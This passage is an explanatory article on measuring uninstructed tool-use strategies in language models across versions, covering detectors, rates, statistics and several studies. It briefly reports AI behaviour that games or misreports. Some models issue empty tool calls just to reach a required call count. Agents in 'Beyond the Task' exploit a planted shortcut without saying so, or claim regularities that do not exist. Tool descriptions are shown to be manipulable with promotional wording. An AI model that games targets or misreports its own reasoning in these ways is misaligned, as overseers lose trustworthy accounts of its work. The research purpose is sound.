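# Measuring uninstructed tool-use strategies in language models and reporting them across model versions

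## What an uninstructed tool-use strategy is and how its frequency is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing and then, usually, from further training on tasks that can be graded. On its own, the model can only write text, so developers connect it to tools, which are outside functions such as a code runner, a search engine or an image cropper. The model can call a tool and then read the result.

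A model with tools has to decide whether to call one, which one to call, and what to do with the result. Models often make these decisions in recurring ways that nobody using them has asked for. For example, some search a long document with code instead of reading it, and some test a repair before submitting it. Such a pattern is an uninstructed strategy if it recurs, serves the task, and isn't requested in any usage guidance. Usage guidance is any text the model sees at run time about when or how to use a tool. It can appear in the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message), the tool descriptions, or worked examples. The definition deliberately leaves out training, so testing repairs still counts as uninstructed if a developer trained the model to do it but didn't request it in the text the model sees at run time.

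These strategies often accompany better scores, and they change from one model version to the next. Researchers must count how often the strategies occur before they can explain either observation.

### From one tool call to a trajectory

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides a tool call into five steps. First, the developer's software sends the model a question about the weather in Paris and a list of tools, one of which takes a location and returns the weather. Second, the model replies with a short structured text that names the tool and gives "Paris, France" as the location. Third, the software runs the function. Fourth, it sends the conversation back to the model with the result added, say 25 degrees. Fifth, the model answers the user or asks for another call. The developer's software is called the harness (some authors say "scaffold"). The model can use files and websites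 only by writing requests to the harness and reading the results.

A trajectory is the full record of one run: the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. Suppose a user asks when a payment service first failed, and the answer is in a log file of 40,000 lines. The model has one tool that reads a file and another that searches it. It searches for "payment error" and gets eleven matching lines, the earliest at line 31,207. It then reads lines 31,190 to 31,230, finds that the first failure was a timeout two lines before the match, and answers. If nothing in the model's input instructed it to search first, searching before reading was an uninstructed strategy.

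The harness has to allow such a choice. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* describes an earlier design in which software retrieved snippets of code and gave them to the company's model, Claude, before each response. No one could observe how Claude looked for context until it had a text-search tool and could do the searching itself.

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 trajectories from three models on ten office-like tasks. One task asked for an exact figure, and the model had to find the relevant table among four data files. None of the 29 available tools was specifically for tables, so the model had to think of writing Python code. IBM's Granite 4 Small succeeded in 2 of 30 runs. In one, it read only the first five lines of a file, enough to learn the layout, and then wrote code to process the rest. In the other, it read the whole file before writing code.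 In some of the failed runs, the model ended up estimating the figure by eye and was far off.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Researchers often call such behaviour emergent, and the word can mean three different things.

"Uninstructed" can mean that the prompt did not ask for the behaviour. An outsider can check this by reading everything the model received, if they have access to it.

"Uninstructed" can also mean that training never demonstrated the behaviour. This is a much stronger claim, and almost nobody outside the developer can test it, because the training data are not public. The available evidence suggests that training strongly influences tool habits. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 38 models through one harness and found that GPT models prefer to change code with a patch command in a particular format, while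 Grok 4.20 does poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing and better with separate ones. They treat these preferences as a by-product of training. Roig makes a similar inference from two DeepSeek models with the same architecture. V3 scored 59.4% on the full test suite, while V3.1, which had extensive further training by reinforcement learning, scored 92.2%. In a middle case, training that rewards passing tests may produce a habit of testing without ever showing the model an example of it.

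In the oldest sense used in this literature, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*). Researchers still dispute whether the sudden jumps catalogued in that paper are real or come from the choice of metric, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) recount in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Their survey favours a stricter test, which requires a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability. Counting tool calls cannot show that such a mechanism exists. People who follow model releases use the size definition more loosely, to mean "absent from the earlier version", but a new release can differ from the old one in its training data, tools and default prompt as well as its size.

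One episode shows how these meanings differ. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that when the company launched a web search tool, its engineers noticed Claude kept adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results. The behaviour appears to have been unprompted, since the engineers had not wanted it. It is unclear from the account whether anything in training demonstrated it or whether earlier models did it too. Because it made the results worse, it was a habit rather than a strategy. The engineers corrected it by rewriting the tool's description, which shows how much a description can affect the way a model uses a tool.

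### How much guidance the model sees

Test conditions differ in how much guidance they give the model about using tools. At the lowest level, the model has no tool and can't show a tool-use strategy, but its score provides a baseline for interpreting the same model's score when a tool is available. At the next level, the model gets a tool description and no other guidance. Counting how often a strategy appears at this level comes closest to measuring what the model does unasked, as long as the harness lets the model choose whether to use the tool. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface lets a developer forbid tool calls, require a call to any one of the tools, require a particular tool, or let Claude decide, and only results from the last setting can show Claude's inclinations.

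A prompt can also encourage tool use in general without naming a strategy. The harness that Gupta and colleagues built gives Claude models a numerical target, such as "make 50+ tool calls". Under the same wording, Gemini and Grok models often issued empty calls until they reached the number, so the harness tells those models only to use tools as much as possible. Researchers who gave models a general-purpose computer for tasks outside programming also used an encouraging prompt. Such encouragement raises the number of calls, and with it the chance that any given strategy appears.

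The most explicit guidance names the strategy. Granite 4 Small tended to guess the names of database tables instead of looking them up, and it solved one of Roig's database tasks in 13 of 30 runs. When a version of the task told it to begin with the tool that lists the tables and columns, it succeeded in all 30 runs. This improvement is useful to anyone deploying the model, but the second set of runs can't be used to count uninstructed strategies because it measures how well the model follows instructions.

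Most studies that get the level of guidance wrong do so by accident, because they overlook guidance outside the prompt, most obviously in the tool description. Anthropic asks developers to state there when Claude should use the tool. Even if a researcher leaves the system prompt blank, Anthropic's API builds one from the tool definitions and includes a line that Claude can use the tools to answer the question. OpenAI likewise inserts the definitions into the system message.

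Small changes to a tool's description can greatly change how often a model uses it. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two tools that did exactly the same thing. To one description they added a sentence calling the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and urging its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used that tool correctly in 78.3% of test cases and the other in 10.5%. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. The order of the tools also matters. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool on the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders. These tests used equivalent tools and models from 2024 and 2025, and the effects may be smaller when a current model has a real reason to prefer one tool. Still, if a study rewords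 a description between two model versions, a difference in tool use may come from the new wording rather than the new model.

Default prompts can also contain instructions that are easy to miss, and in coding they often spell out strategies that a researcher might credit to the model. The prompt in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), which follows that of the open-source harness OpenHands, tells the model to find relevant code with the search command `grep` and to write a script that reproduces the fault before attempting a fix. *Lita* (2025) quotes a "Recommended Workflow" with much the same steps from another harness, mini-SWE-agent, and objects that the workflow constrains how the model uses its tools. A model that writes a reproduction script under either prompt is following instructions.

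A product's default instructions also change along with its model. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chat product. The newer prompt includes an instruction to try a tool before asking the user for missing information. Anyone who compared the two versions in that product and found more tool calls could not tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the prompt. Willison also notes that the published prompts leave out the tool descriptions. A change in July 2026 removed instructions instead. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding product, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.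 Anthropic moved some of that text, putting tool instructions in the tool descriptions and advice on verifying work in separate files that the model loads when it needs them.

Even a bare tool definition contains hints. Anthropic observes that a to-do tool whose status field offers "pending", "in progress" and "completed" already suggests how to use it. Roig's file reader has optional fields for a start line and an end line, which strongly suggest reading a file in parts. The model may also receive guidance during a run, since Anthropic advises developers to write error messages and truncation notices that steer it toward narrower searches. No study can remove every such hint, but a researcher can save the exact text the model received, including tool definitions and returned messages, so that readers can judge how uninstructed the strategy was.

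### Detectors and how to check them

A detector determines whether a strategy is present in a trajectory. It may be a pattern rule, a human reader or a second language model.

A pattern rule is code that checks a trajectory for a pattern, such as a search call on a file before the first read of that file. It gives the same answer every time and takes little compute, which let Gupta and colleagues analyse about 154,000 trajectories. One of their rules detects backtracking in software repair. At each point, it computes the share of a known correct fix that the model's changes have not yet reproduced, and it counts an edit as backtracking if that share goes up. The definition is exact, but it depends on a finite collection of known fixes, so a model working towards a valid fix outside that collection could appear to make no progress.

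Precision and recall describe how well a rule works. Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that contain the strategy. Recall is the share of trajectories containing the strategy that the rule flags. Suppose people read 200 trajectories and find the strategy in 40, while the rule flags 50, 36 of which contain it. Its precision is 36/50, or 72%, and its recall is 36/40, or 90%. The rule would give a frequency of 25%, while the readers found 20%. Measuring recall requires reading a random sample of the trajectories that the rule did not flag.

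A rule that misses some cases distorts a comparison between versions more if it misses a larger share in one version than in the other. Suppose both versions search before reading in 40% of runs, but the old one uses the search tool while the new one often searches with a few lines of Python. If the rule catches 90% of the old version's cases and 60% of the new one's, the measured rates are 36% and 24%, a false decline. Changing the harness can also create a false difference. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, warn that putting records from different systems into one format does not make events with the same label mean the same thing.

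Human readers cope better with variety, and they can notice strategies that nobody listed in advance, as Roig did by forming the categories while reading. But reading takes time. A single trajectory in that study typically ran to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments), so Roig sampled 30 of roughly 240 runs per model and task. Readers also disagree, so the usual check is to have two people label the same trajectories independently and correct their agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa does this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters most for rare strategies. If two readers each mark 10 of 100 trajectories and coincide on 5, they agree on 90 of the 100, but chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44.

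A judging model can read thousands of trajectories as flexibly as a person would. Its labels need both checks (precision and recall against human labels, and agreement with its own labels on a second pass) because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model's labels depend on how the analyst sets it up. The judge also needs an instruction to look at what the agent did. In *Beyond the Task* (2026), researchers planted a regularity in the agents' surroundings that revealed which room held a wanted item. With the regularity switched on, GPT-6.1 Sol went to the right room first 23 percentage points more often, yet it stated the shortcut in only 7% of episodes, compared with 67% for Gemini 4 Argon. A judge relying on the agents' words would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon used the shortcut and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly did. Agents' words can also overstate shortcut use, since the agents claimed to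 see a regularity in 27% to 67% of episodes when every regularity was switched off.

### What to divide by

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which a strategy appears at least once. It is easy to understand and is usually what people mean by "the model does this 40% of the time". Other denominators can give very different figures from the same data. For example, suppose 20 runs contain 300 turns (messages from the model) and 360 tool calls. The model needed something from a long file on 16 occasions and searched first on 12 of them, which were spread across 8 runs.

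| Denominator | Count | Rate | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 8 of 20 | 40% | Longer runs, more tasks with long files |
| Turn | 12 of 300 | 4% | How much other work the model does |
| Call | 12 of 360 | 3.3% | Extra calls of any kind |
| Occasion | 12 of 16 | 75% | What the analyst accepts as an occasion |

The rate per run can mislead when comparing versions because it rises with the number of opportunities in each run. A model that uses a strategy on 5% of its opportunities will use it at least once in 40% of runs with ten opportunities and 79% of runs with thirty. A newer model that works longer, or an older one on a higher setting for reasoning effort (how much a model thinks and acts before it answers), will therefore seem to have adopted the strategy even if its rate per opportunity has not changed. A prompt that asks for fifty or more tool calls has the same effect.

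Dividing by the number of occasions removes most of this, but it requires deciding what counts as an occasion. That decision should depend on the task, not on what the model does. Otherwise, a model that never opens long files would be recorded as having no occasions to use the strategy. The simplest solution is to choose tasks that each contain exactly one occasion. Roig's single-table task, which involves finding an exact average over a data file, comes close. Every run calls for code, so each run counts as one occasion, and Granite 4 Small failed all 30.

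Published studies may define their rates differently. Faghih and colleagues count a tool as used in a test case if the model called it at least once with correct arguments and never with wrong ones. A model can call both twin tools in the same test case, so their rates need not add up to 100%. In one of their comparisons, the rates were 55.0% and 46.5%, which add up to 101.5%.

### How sure a rate is

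Suppose an old model shows a strategy in 3 of 20 runs and a new one shows it in 9 of 20, so the rate triples from 15% to 45%. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur if the version made no difference and the 12 runs with the strategy fell at random between the two groups of 20. The probability is about 8% (p = 0.08), so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The versions may still differ. The exact 95% interval is 3% to 38% for the old rate and 23% to 68% for the new one, so the data are compatible with no change or a very large one. With the same proportions in 40 runs each (6 and 18), p would fall to about 0.007.

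The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If a model always searches on one task and never on others, five runs of that task are not five independent observations. Gupta and colleagues sensibly ran every model five times on each benchmark, but an analyst who wants to generalise to new tasks should resample whole tasks rather than single runs.

A count of zero needs the most care, because "absent in the earlier version" sounds like a fact about the model. In *Beyond the Task*, the shortcut sometimes pointed to the wrong room, and no agent remarked on this in any of the 60 standard episodes. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no cases in 60 independent runs would be (1 − p)^60, which stays above 5% until p reaches 4.9%. So a strategy seen in 0 of 60 runs may still have a true rate of up to about 5%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. If the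 detector catches only half of the real cases, the bound doubles to about 10%.

If the old version showed the strategy 0 times in 60, the new version therefore has to show it at least 6 times in 60, a rate of 10%, for the two-sided p to drop below 0.05. At 4 of 60, p is 0.12, and at 5 of 60 it is 0.06.

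## Deciding whether to call a tool: code execution in mathematics

The simplest uninstructed strategy is calling the tool at all. Competition mathematics is a good domain for studying this because a program can check the answers, and a short Python script can do much of the calculation that language models get wrong. The detector only has to determine whether the model ran any code.

### Rewarding correct answers and nothing else

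*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) introduces ZeroTIR, a method that produces this habit through training (TIR stands for "tool-integrated reasoning"). It starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained further to follow instructions. The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion parameters (7B). The model wrote 16 attempts at each of a set of maths problems with known answers. An attempt earned a reward only if its final answer was right, and reinforcement learning then made the choices in successful attempts more likely. The reward did not depend on whether an attempt used code, and this stage of training included no demonstrations of tool use.

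In each attempt, the model writes until it finishes, gives a final answer or opens a block of Python code. Finishing or giving a final answer ends the attempt. If the model opens a code block, the harness lets it complete the block, runs the code on a separate server, adds the output to the text and lets the model continue. The model can repeat this until it reaches a cap, which was 20 calls in the main 7B run. The model is trained only on the text it wrote itself, not on the code's output.

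The share of answers that contained code dipped early in training, when the model still struggled to write useful code, and then climbed. The researchers tested the finished model on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 30 problems a year, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The average gives the three tests equal weight.

| 7B model | Tool | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Average | Answers with code |
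|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroTIR | Yes | 50.0% | 26.7% | 80.2% | 52.3% | 89% |
| SimpleRL-Zero | No | 33.3% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 39.1% | 0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | No | 16.7% | 10.0% | 82.2% | 36.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | No | 13.3% | 20.0% | 75.8% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Yes | 16.7% | 0.0% | 76.4% | 31.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | No | 13.3% | 6.7% | 83.2% | 34.4% | 0% |
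| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Yes | 20.0% | 26.7% | 78.0% | 41.6% | 95% |

The paper mainly compares ZeroTIR, which scored 52.3%, with SimpleRL-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without tools, which scored 39.1%. The two are not closely matched. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025), a parallel study of the same idea, lists SimpleRL-Zero with the same scores as this paper does, but among models built on Qwen2.5-Math, a base model with extra mathematical training. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a better control because it shares ZeroTIR's base model, training problems and learning algorithm. ZeroTIR leads it by a wider margin, 16 points. That lead comes entirely from AIME, where ZeroTIR solved 23 of the 60 problems and the control solved 8 (p = 0.003 by Fisher's exact test). The control did slightly better on MATH500.

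The benefit also appears across training runs. Over seven contests and benchmarks, ZeroTIR averaged 31.0% and Open-Reasoner-Zero averaged 18.9%. Other 7B versions of ZeroTIR, with different caps, algorithms and training problems, averaged between 29.1% and 32.1%. The 50% score on AIME 2024 is less reliable, because the other versions scored between 30% and 40%.

A further run shows how much the model's use of code depends on training with the tool. The researchers trained a 7B model on the same problems without code execution, then allowed it four calls per problem in the test. Its "code ratio" was 0.143, against 3.49 for the main model. This ratio is presumably the average number of calls per answer, since a share of answers can't exceed 1. That would explain why the main model has a code figure of 89% in one table and 3.49 in another.

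### A tool that the model never used

When Qwen2.5-Instruct, Alibaba's own finished version of the base model, had access to the tool, it ran code in none of its answers, and its average fell from 36.4% to 31.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which has a built-in mode for mixing reasoning with code, used the tool in 95% of its answers and gained about 7 points. The two models are the same size and come from the same company, so the difference in tool use most likely reflects their training.

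The fall in Qwen2.5-Instruct's score is harder to interpret. The model never ran code, so bad code can't have lowered its score. Either the altered prompt hurt its performance, or the fall was mostly chance. Later experiments with images measured this kind of harm from prompts more carefully.

Judging by the raw counts, the change is probably due to chance. When the tool was available, the model's correct answers went from 4 to 5 on AIME 2024, from 6 to 0 on AIME 2025 and from 379 to 382 on MATH500. It solved 389 of the 560 problems without the tool and 387 with it. The average of the three benchmark scores exaggerates the change because it gives one AIME problem about 17 times the weight of one MATH500 problem, so a single AIME answer moves it by 1.1 points.

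The drop from 6 to 0 is the worst of three comparisons and was singled out after the results were in, so its p-value of 0.02 overstates the evidence for a real change. With the two AIME years pooled, the drop is from 10 of 60 to 5 of 60 (p = 0.27).

The original score of 20.0% on AIME 2025 may be unusually high. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same model without tools ten times on each AIME set and three times on MATH500. It averaged 12.3% on AIME 2024, 7.3% on AIME 2025 and 77.1% on MATH500, for an overall average of 32.2%. Measured from that average, the fall is 1.2 points instead of 5.4, about the effect of one AIME problem. Their harness and settings differed from ZeroTIR's, so this comparison is only approximate.

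Differences of this size are common on AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeated runs of nine models on small benchmarks, and they recommend at least ten runs. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two separate sets of five runs can give different results. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 eight times with each of three random seeds (starting values for the random choices in its output), and the three averages ranged from 42.9% to 47.5%. Results also differ between laboratories. Without tools, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct scored 6.7% on AIME 2025 in the ZeroTIR paper and 16.7% in *ToRL*.

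The usage rate is much more certain than the score. If the harness recognised every attempt to run code, zero uses in 560 answers imply a true rate below about 0.5% on problems like these.

### What "without tool examples" leaves open

ZeroTIR describes its model's code use as "spontaneous", but it excluded demonstrations of tool use only from the reinforcement learning stage. Pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage in which the base model learned to continue text, may well have included some. Public tutorials and notebooks often show a block of Python followed by its output, the same format that ZeroTIR's loop relies on.

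Another reason to expect some earlier exposure is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. If the base model had never opened a Python block, the server would have had nothing to run, and no reward could have encouraged it to use code.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 training steps, so the model often wrote code from the outset. However, their prompt asked it to combine reasoning "with programs", and they started from the maths-specialised base model. The 40% therefore shows that the model could already write code, but it may have done so largely because of the prompt.

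Pretraining experiments point the same way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained small models on different mixtures of text and tested them with a few worked examples in the prompt. A model trained only on mathematical text solved 6.5% of the problems in the MATH benchmark by writing Python, compared with 13.5% for a model trained on both mathematical text and code. Neither model had yet been trained to use tools.

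*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 when researchers rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so much of the gain probably came from something the model already had. One explanation is that a quirk of the training algorithm amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in code.

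The review describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and it completed 21.2% of them word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 3.8%. The other explanation is that strong models improve under almost any reward. Wu and colleagues lean towards this one, because random rewards also helped Qwen on a set of logic puzzles that showed no sign of leakage. The dispute is unresolved, but all three explanations attribute much of the result to the model's earlier training. ZeroTIR is good evidence that rewards can make a model's occasional code use regular, but it is only weak evidence that the training text contained nothing similar.

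### How much tool use depends on the prompt

A tester working with a finished model can still vary the prompt. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. They wrote 2,250 single-step test tasks, split equally between easy, medium and hard. An easy calculation might be 20 + 20, while a hard one multiplies numbers in the billions. Some hard tasks ask about invented entities, so the model can find the answer only by using the tool. The researchers kept the tools fixed and tried five instructions about using them. For Qwen3-32B, the average totals over three runs were as follows.

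| Mode | Instruction | Tool calls | Calls per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Tool use is mandatory | 2,559 | 114 |
| Default | No requirement | 2,404 | 107 |
| Necessary | Use tools only if necessary | 2,394 | 106 |
| Sparse | Tools are expensive, use sparingly | 1,912 | 85 |
| No Tool | Do not use any tools | 451 | 20 |

Only the default mode can reveal an uninstructed strategy, but the other modes give rates to compare it with. If a model calls tools about as often by default as when forced to, its tool use hardly depends on being told to. A default rate close to the rate when tools are banned means that the model mostly calls tools when told to. Qwen3-32B's default total lies 93% of the way from the No Tool total to the Force total, so nearly all of its tool use on these tasks was spontaneous in the run-time sense.

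Adoption rates would suit this calculation better than totals, because a total also rises when a model calls a tool several times on one task. For example, on 250 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts, Qwen3-4B made 802 searches by default but only 367 when the prompt made tool use mandatory. It probably searched repeatedly by default and stopped sooner when tool use was mandatory. The bottom of the scale is also not zero, since Qwen3-32B made 451 calls despite the ban.

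A model that uses tools spontaneously can still overuse them, meaning that it calls a tool for problems it can solve alone. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, although it can solve about three quarters of such tasks without a tool. Discouraging prompts can cause the opposite error, underuse. Under the "sparse" instruction, Qwen3-14B cut its calls from 2,211 to 1,020, and its accuracy dropped from 93.7% to 77.3% because it had given up many calls that it needed. Llama-3.3-70B also made fewer calls under that instruction, but its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.1% to 84.2%.

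A count of completed tool calls doesn't show whether a model chose to answer directly or tried to call a tool and failed. In the same study, when the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, it made an average of two calls in total across all 2,250 tasks, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model often wrote that it would call a tool but didn't produce a valid call. Qwen2.5-Instruct's zero might have a similar cause, since ZeroTIR's harness runs code only if the model opens the block with the expected marker.

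### Need depends on the model

To identify overuse and underuse, a tester has to know which problems require the tool. This varies by model, because a multiplication that one model gets wrong may be easy for another. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore define need separately for each model. They run the model ten times on each problem without the tool, and count the tool as necessary if the model fails at least once. They then offer the tool and record whether the model calls it.

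They applied this to four small models and 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator as the tool. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Model | Problems needing the tool | Problems with a call | Call rate when needed | Call rate when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 49% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 18% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 19% | 26% | 14% |
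| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 28% | 25% | 31% |

The overall call rate doesn't show whether a model calls the tool when it needs to. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator about equally often, but Llama-3.1-8B needed it for twice as many problems and so missed many more necessary calls. Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator. Llama-3.2-3B had the worst judgement of the four, since it called the calculator more often on problems it could solve alone than on those it couldn't.

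These patterns also vary with the task. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions for which the models could use a search tool, Qwen3-8B switched to underusing the tool and Qwen3-4B to overusing it. All of these models are small, so their rates may not resemble those of the strongest models in late 2026. But a tester can apply the same procedure to any model that can attempt the task without the tool.

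The definition is strict, and the result depends on the number of tool-free runs. A model that solves a problem 98% of the time has an 18% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of runs from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed the tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7%. Comparisons between versions must therefore use the same number of runs and the same sampling settings. The definition also doesn't establish that the tool would help, because a model may fail a problem even with code. A tester can find such cases by rerunning the problem with tool use mandatory.

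Asking the model whether it needs the tool can't replace these runs. When Cheng and colleagues asked this first, the answers poorly predicted actual need, and asking changed whether Qwen3-8B went on to use the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

The model's internal activity was more informative. Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether Qwen3-8B needed the calculator from the activity inside the model as it finished reading a problem. When they forced the model to follow that prediction, the share of arithmetic problems with a wrong decision about calling the calculator fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Sun and colleagues found that such classifiers also predicted need well in all six of their models, but they caution that the classifiers may partly rely on visible signs of difficulty, such as long numbers. These results suggest that a developer could greatly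 improve a model's decisions about tools without making it better at arithmetic.

### When a newer version calls the tool less often

A stronger model needs the tool for fewer problems, so its call rate should fall even if its habits stay the same. ZeroTIR may show this effect. The researchers trained 7B and 32B models with the same algorithm and problems, and compared them under four combinations of caps on calls. The 32B model had the lower code ratio every time. With a cap of four in both training and testing, its ratio was 1.86, against 2.47 for the 7B model, and it also scored higher. ZeroTIR suggests that larger models either solve more problems without code or use code more efficiently, but the ratios alone can't show which explanation is right.

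A hypothetical example shows how to distinguish better judgement about when to run code from a lost habit of running it. Suppose an old version and two possible successors, A and B, each attempt the same 1,000 problems.

| | Old version | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems needing the tool | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Calls on those problems | 360 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 100 (50%) |
| Problems not needing it | 600 | 800 | 800 |
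| Calls on those problems | 120 (20%) | 80 (10%) | 160 (20%) |
| Overall call rate | 48% | 26% | 26% |

Both successors are stronger without the tool, and both call it on 26% of problems overall. Successor A still calls the tool on 90% of the problems it can't reliably solve alone and has halved its rate of unnecessary calls, so its judgement has improved. Successor B makes unnecessary calls at the old rate and now skips half of the calls it needs, so it has partly lost the habit of using the tool. It fails to call the tool on 100 problems that need it, compared with 20 for A.

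The same numbers show how much of the fall comes from reduced need. If a successor had kept the old version's call rates for both kinds of problem, it would have made 180 calls on the 200 problems that need the tool and 160 on the other 800, an overall rate of 34%. So 14 points of the 22-point fall come from greater ability alone. The other 8 points come from changed behaviour, which improved in A and got worse in B.

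This comparison takes a lot of computation, since ten tool-free runs on each of 1,000 problems come to 10,000 runs per version. A tester who only wants to know whether the newer version still tends to call the tool when it needs it can make a smaller comparison, using problems that both versions fail without the tool and solve when required to use it. Both versions need the tool on these problems, so if the newer one calls it less often by default, better judgement about when to call it can't be the reason.

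## A general-purpose computer given for tasks outside programming

A model given a code runner and a maths problem mainly decides whether to run code. A model given a whole computer can also download software, search files or write programs, so a tester has to detect several strategies at once. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the Cheng and colleagues who ran the calculator experiments) gave seven models such a computer for tasks unrelated to software. They write that the models' strategies "emerge naturally". How far their results support this depends on the prompt, the denominator and the baseline.

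### What the models received

Each task ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with Linux, Python, a few scientific libraries and internet access. The model had three tools: `bash` to run any terminal command, `file_editor` to view, create and change files, and `finish` to end the task. A run lasted until the model called `finish` or reached 100 turns. The harness then read the answer from a file that the model was prompted to write.

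In the tool-free condition, the same model answered the same question directly in text. The tasks came from six domains:

- 30 competition maths problems (AIME 2025), with 16 attempts at each
- 650 undergraduate physics problems
- 450 multiple-choice chemistry questions
- 500 multiple-choice medical questions
- 100 questions about sets of long documents, with four attempts at each
- 300 writing tasks with constraints that a program can check

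The document sets averaged about 100,000 tokens. The documents were files in the sandbox condition and part of the prompt in the tool-free condition. A model with internet access might find published answers, so the researchers reworded the problems and read a sample of the trajectories.

Five of the models were large: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2. The other two, Alibaba's code-specialised Qwen3-Coder-30B and general-purpose Qwen3-4B, were smaller. All seven date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, but the measurement problems apply to newer models too.

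### Three strategies and the rules that detected them

The first strategy is fetching outside resources. In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone. It installed RDKit, a chemistry library, which failed to load because of a version conflict. On turn 8 it installed Java, and on turn 12 it looked up the latest release of OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures. By turn 18 it had OPSIN running and had obtained its first structure. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also show a demonstration in which a model downloads a package for PubChem, a public database of compounds, to do a similar conversion.

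The second is managing files. Given long industry reports, a model listed the files on turn 5. On turn 8 it searched for "infringement" and found matches on lines 26 and 252. It then read only lines 240 to 280. On turn 15 it wrote a script to find sentences that mentioned both an infringement and an industry.

The third is computing. In one task, a model had to write three sentences about medieval history with equal numbers of characters and no words in common. It wrote a script to check its drafts and found that they had 90, 95 and 91 characters and that two of them shared the word "the". It then wrote a program that tried combinations of sentence templates and found 363 that met both conditions.

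To count these strategies, the researchers used pattern rules that search the model's commands and code for particular strings.

| Strategy | Examples of what the rules match |
|---|---|
| Outside resources | Installing a package, requesting a web page, using a specialist library such as RDKit |
| File management | Python's `open()`, terminal commands such as `cat` and `grep` |
| Computation | Equation solvers, numerical integration, `while` loops, loops of more than 100 steps |

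The usage rate is the share of turns with at least one match. Averaged over every model except Qwen3-4B, computation appeared in 43.4% of mathematics turns, far more than in any other domain. Outside resources were most common in chemistry, at 18.4% of turns.

The researchers don't report the rules' precision or recall, and the rules probably both miss some relevant uses and count some irrelevant ones. They apply to terminal commands and Python code, so a model that reads a document through `file_editor` would presumably match none of them. A comparison between models could then reflect which file reader each one uses. The examples given for combinatorial search are the Python functions `permutations` and `combinations`. The program that found the 363 combinations used a related function, `product`, which the full rule may also cover. Any `while` loop counts as computation, and a script that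 calls `open()` only to save the final answer counts as file management.

### How much of this the prompt requested

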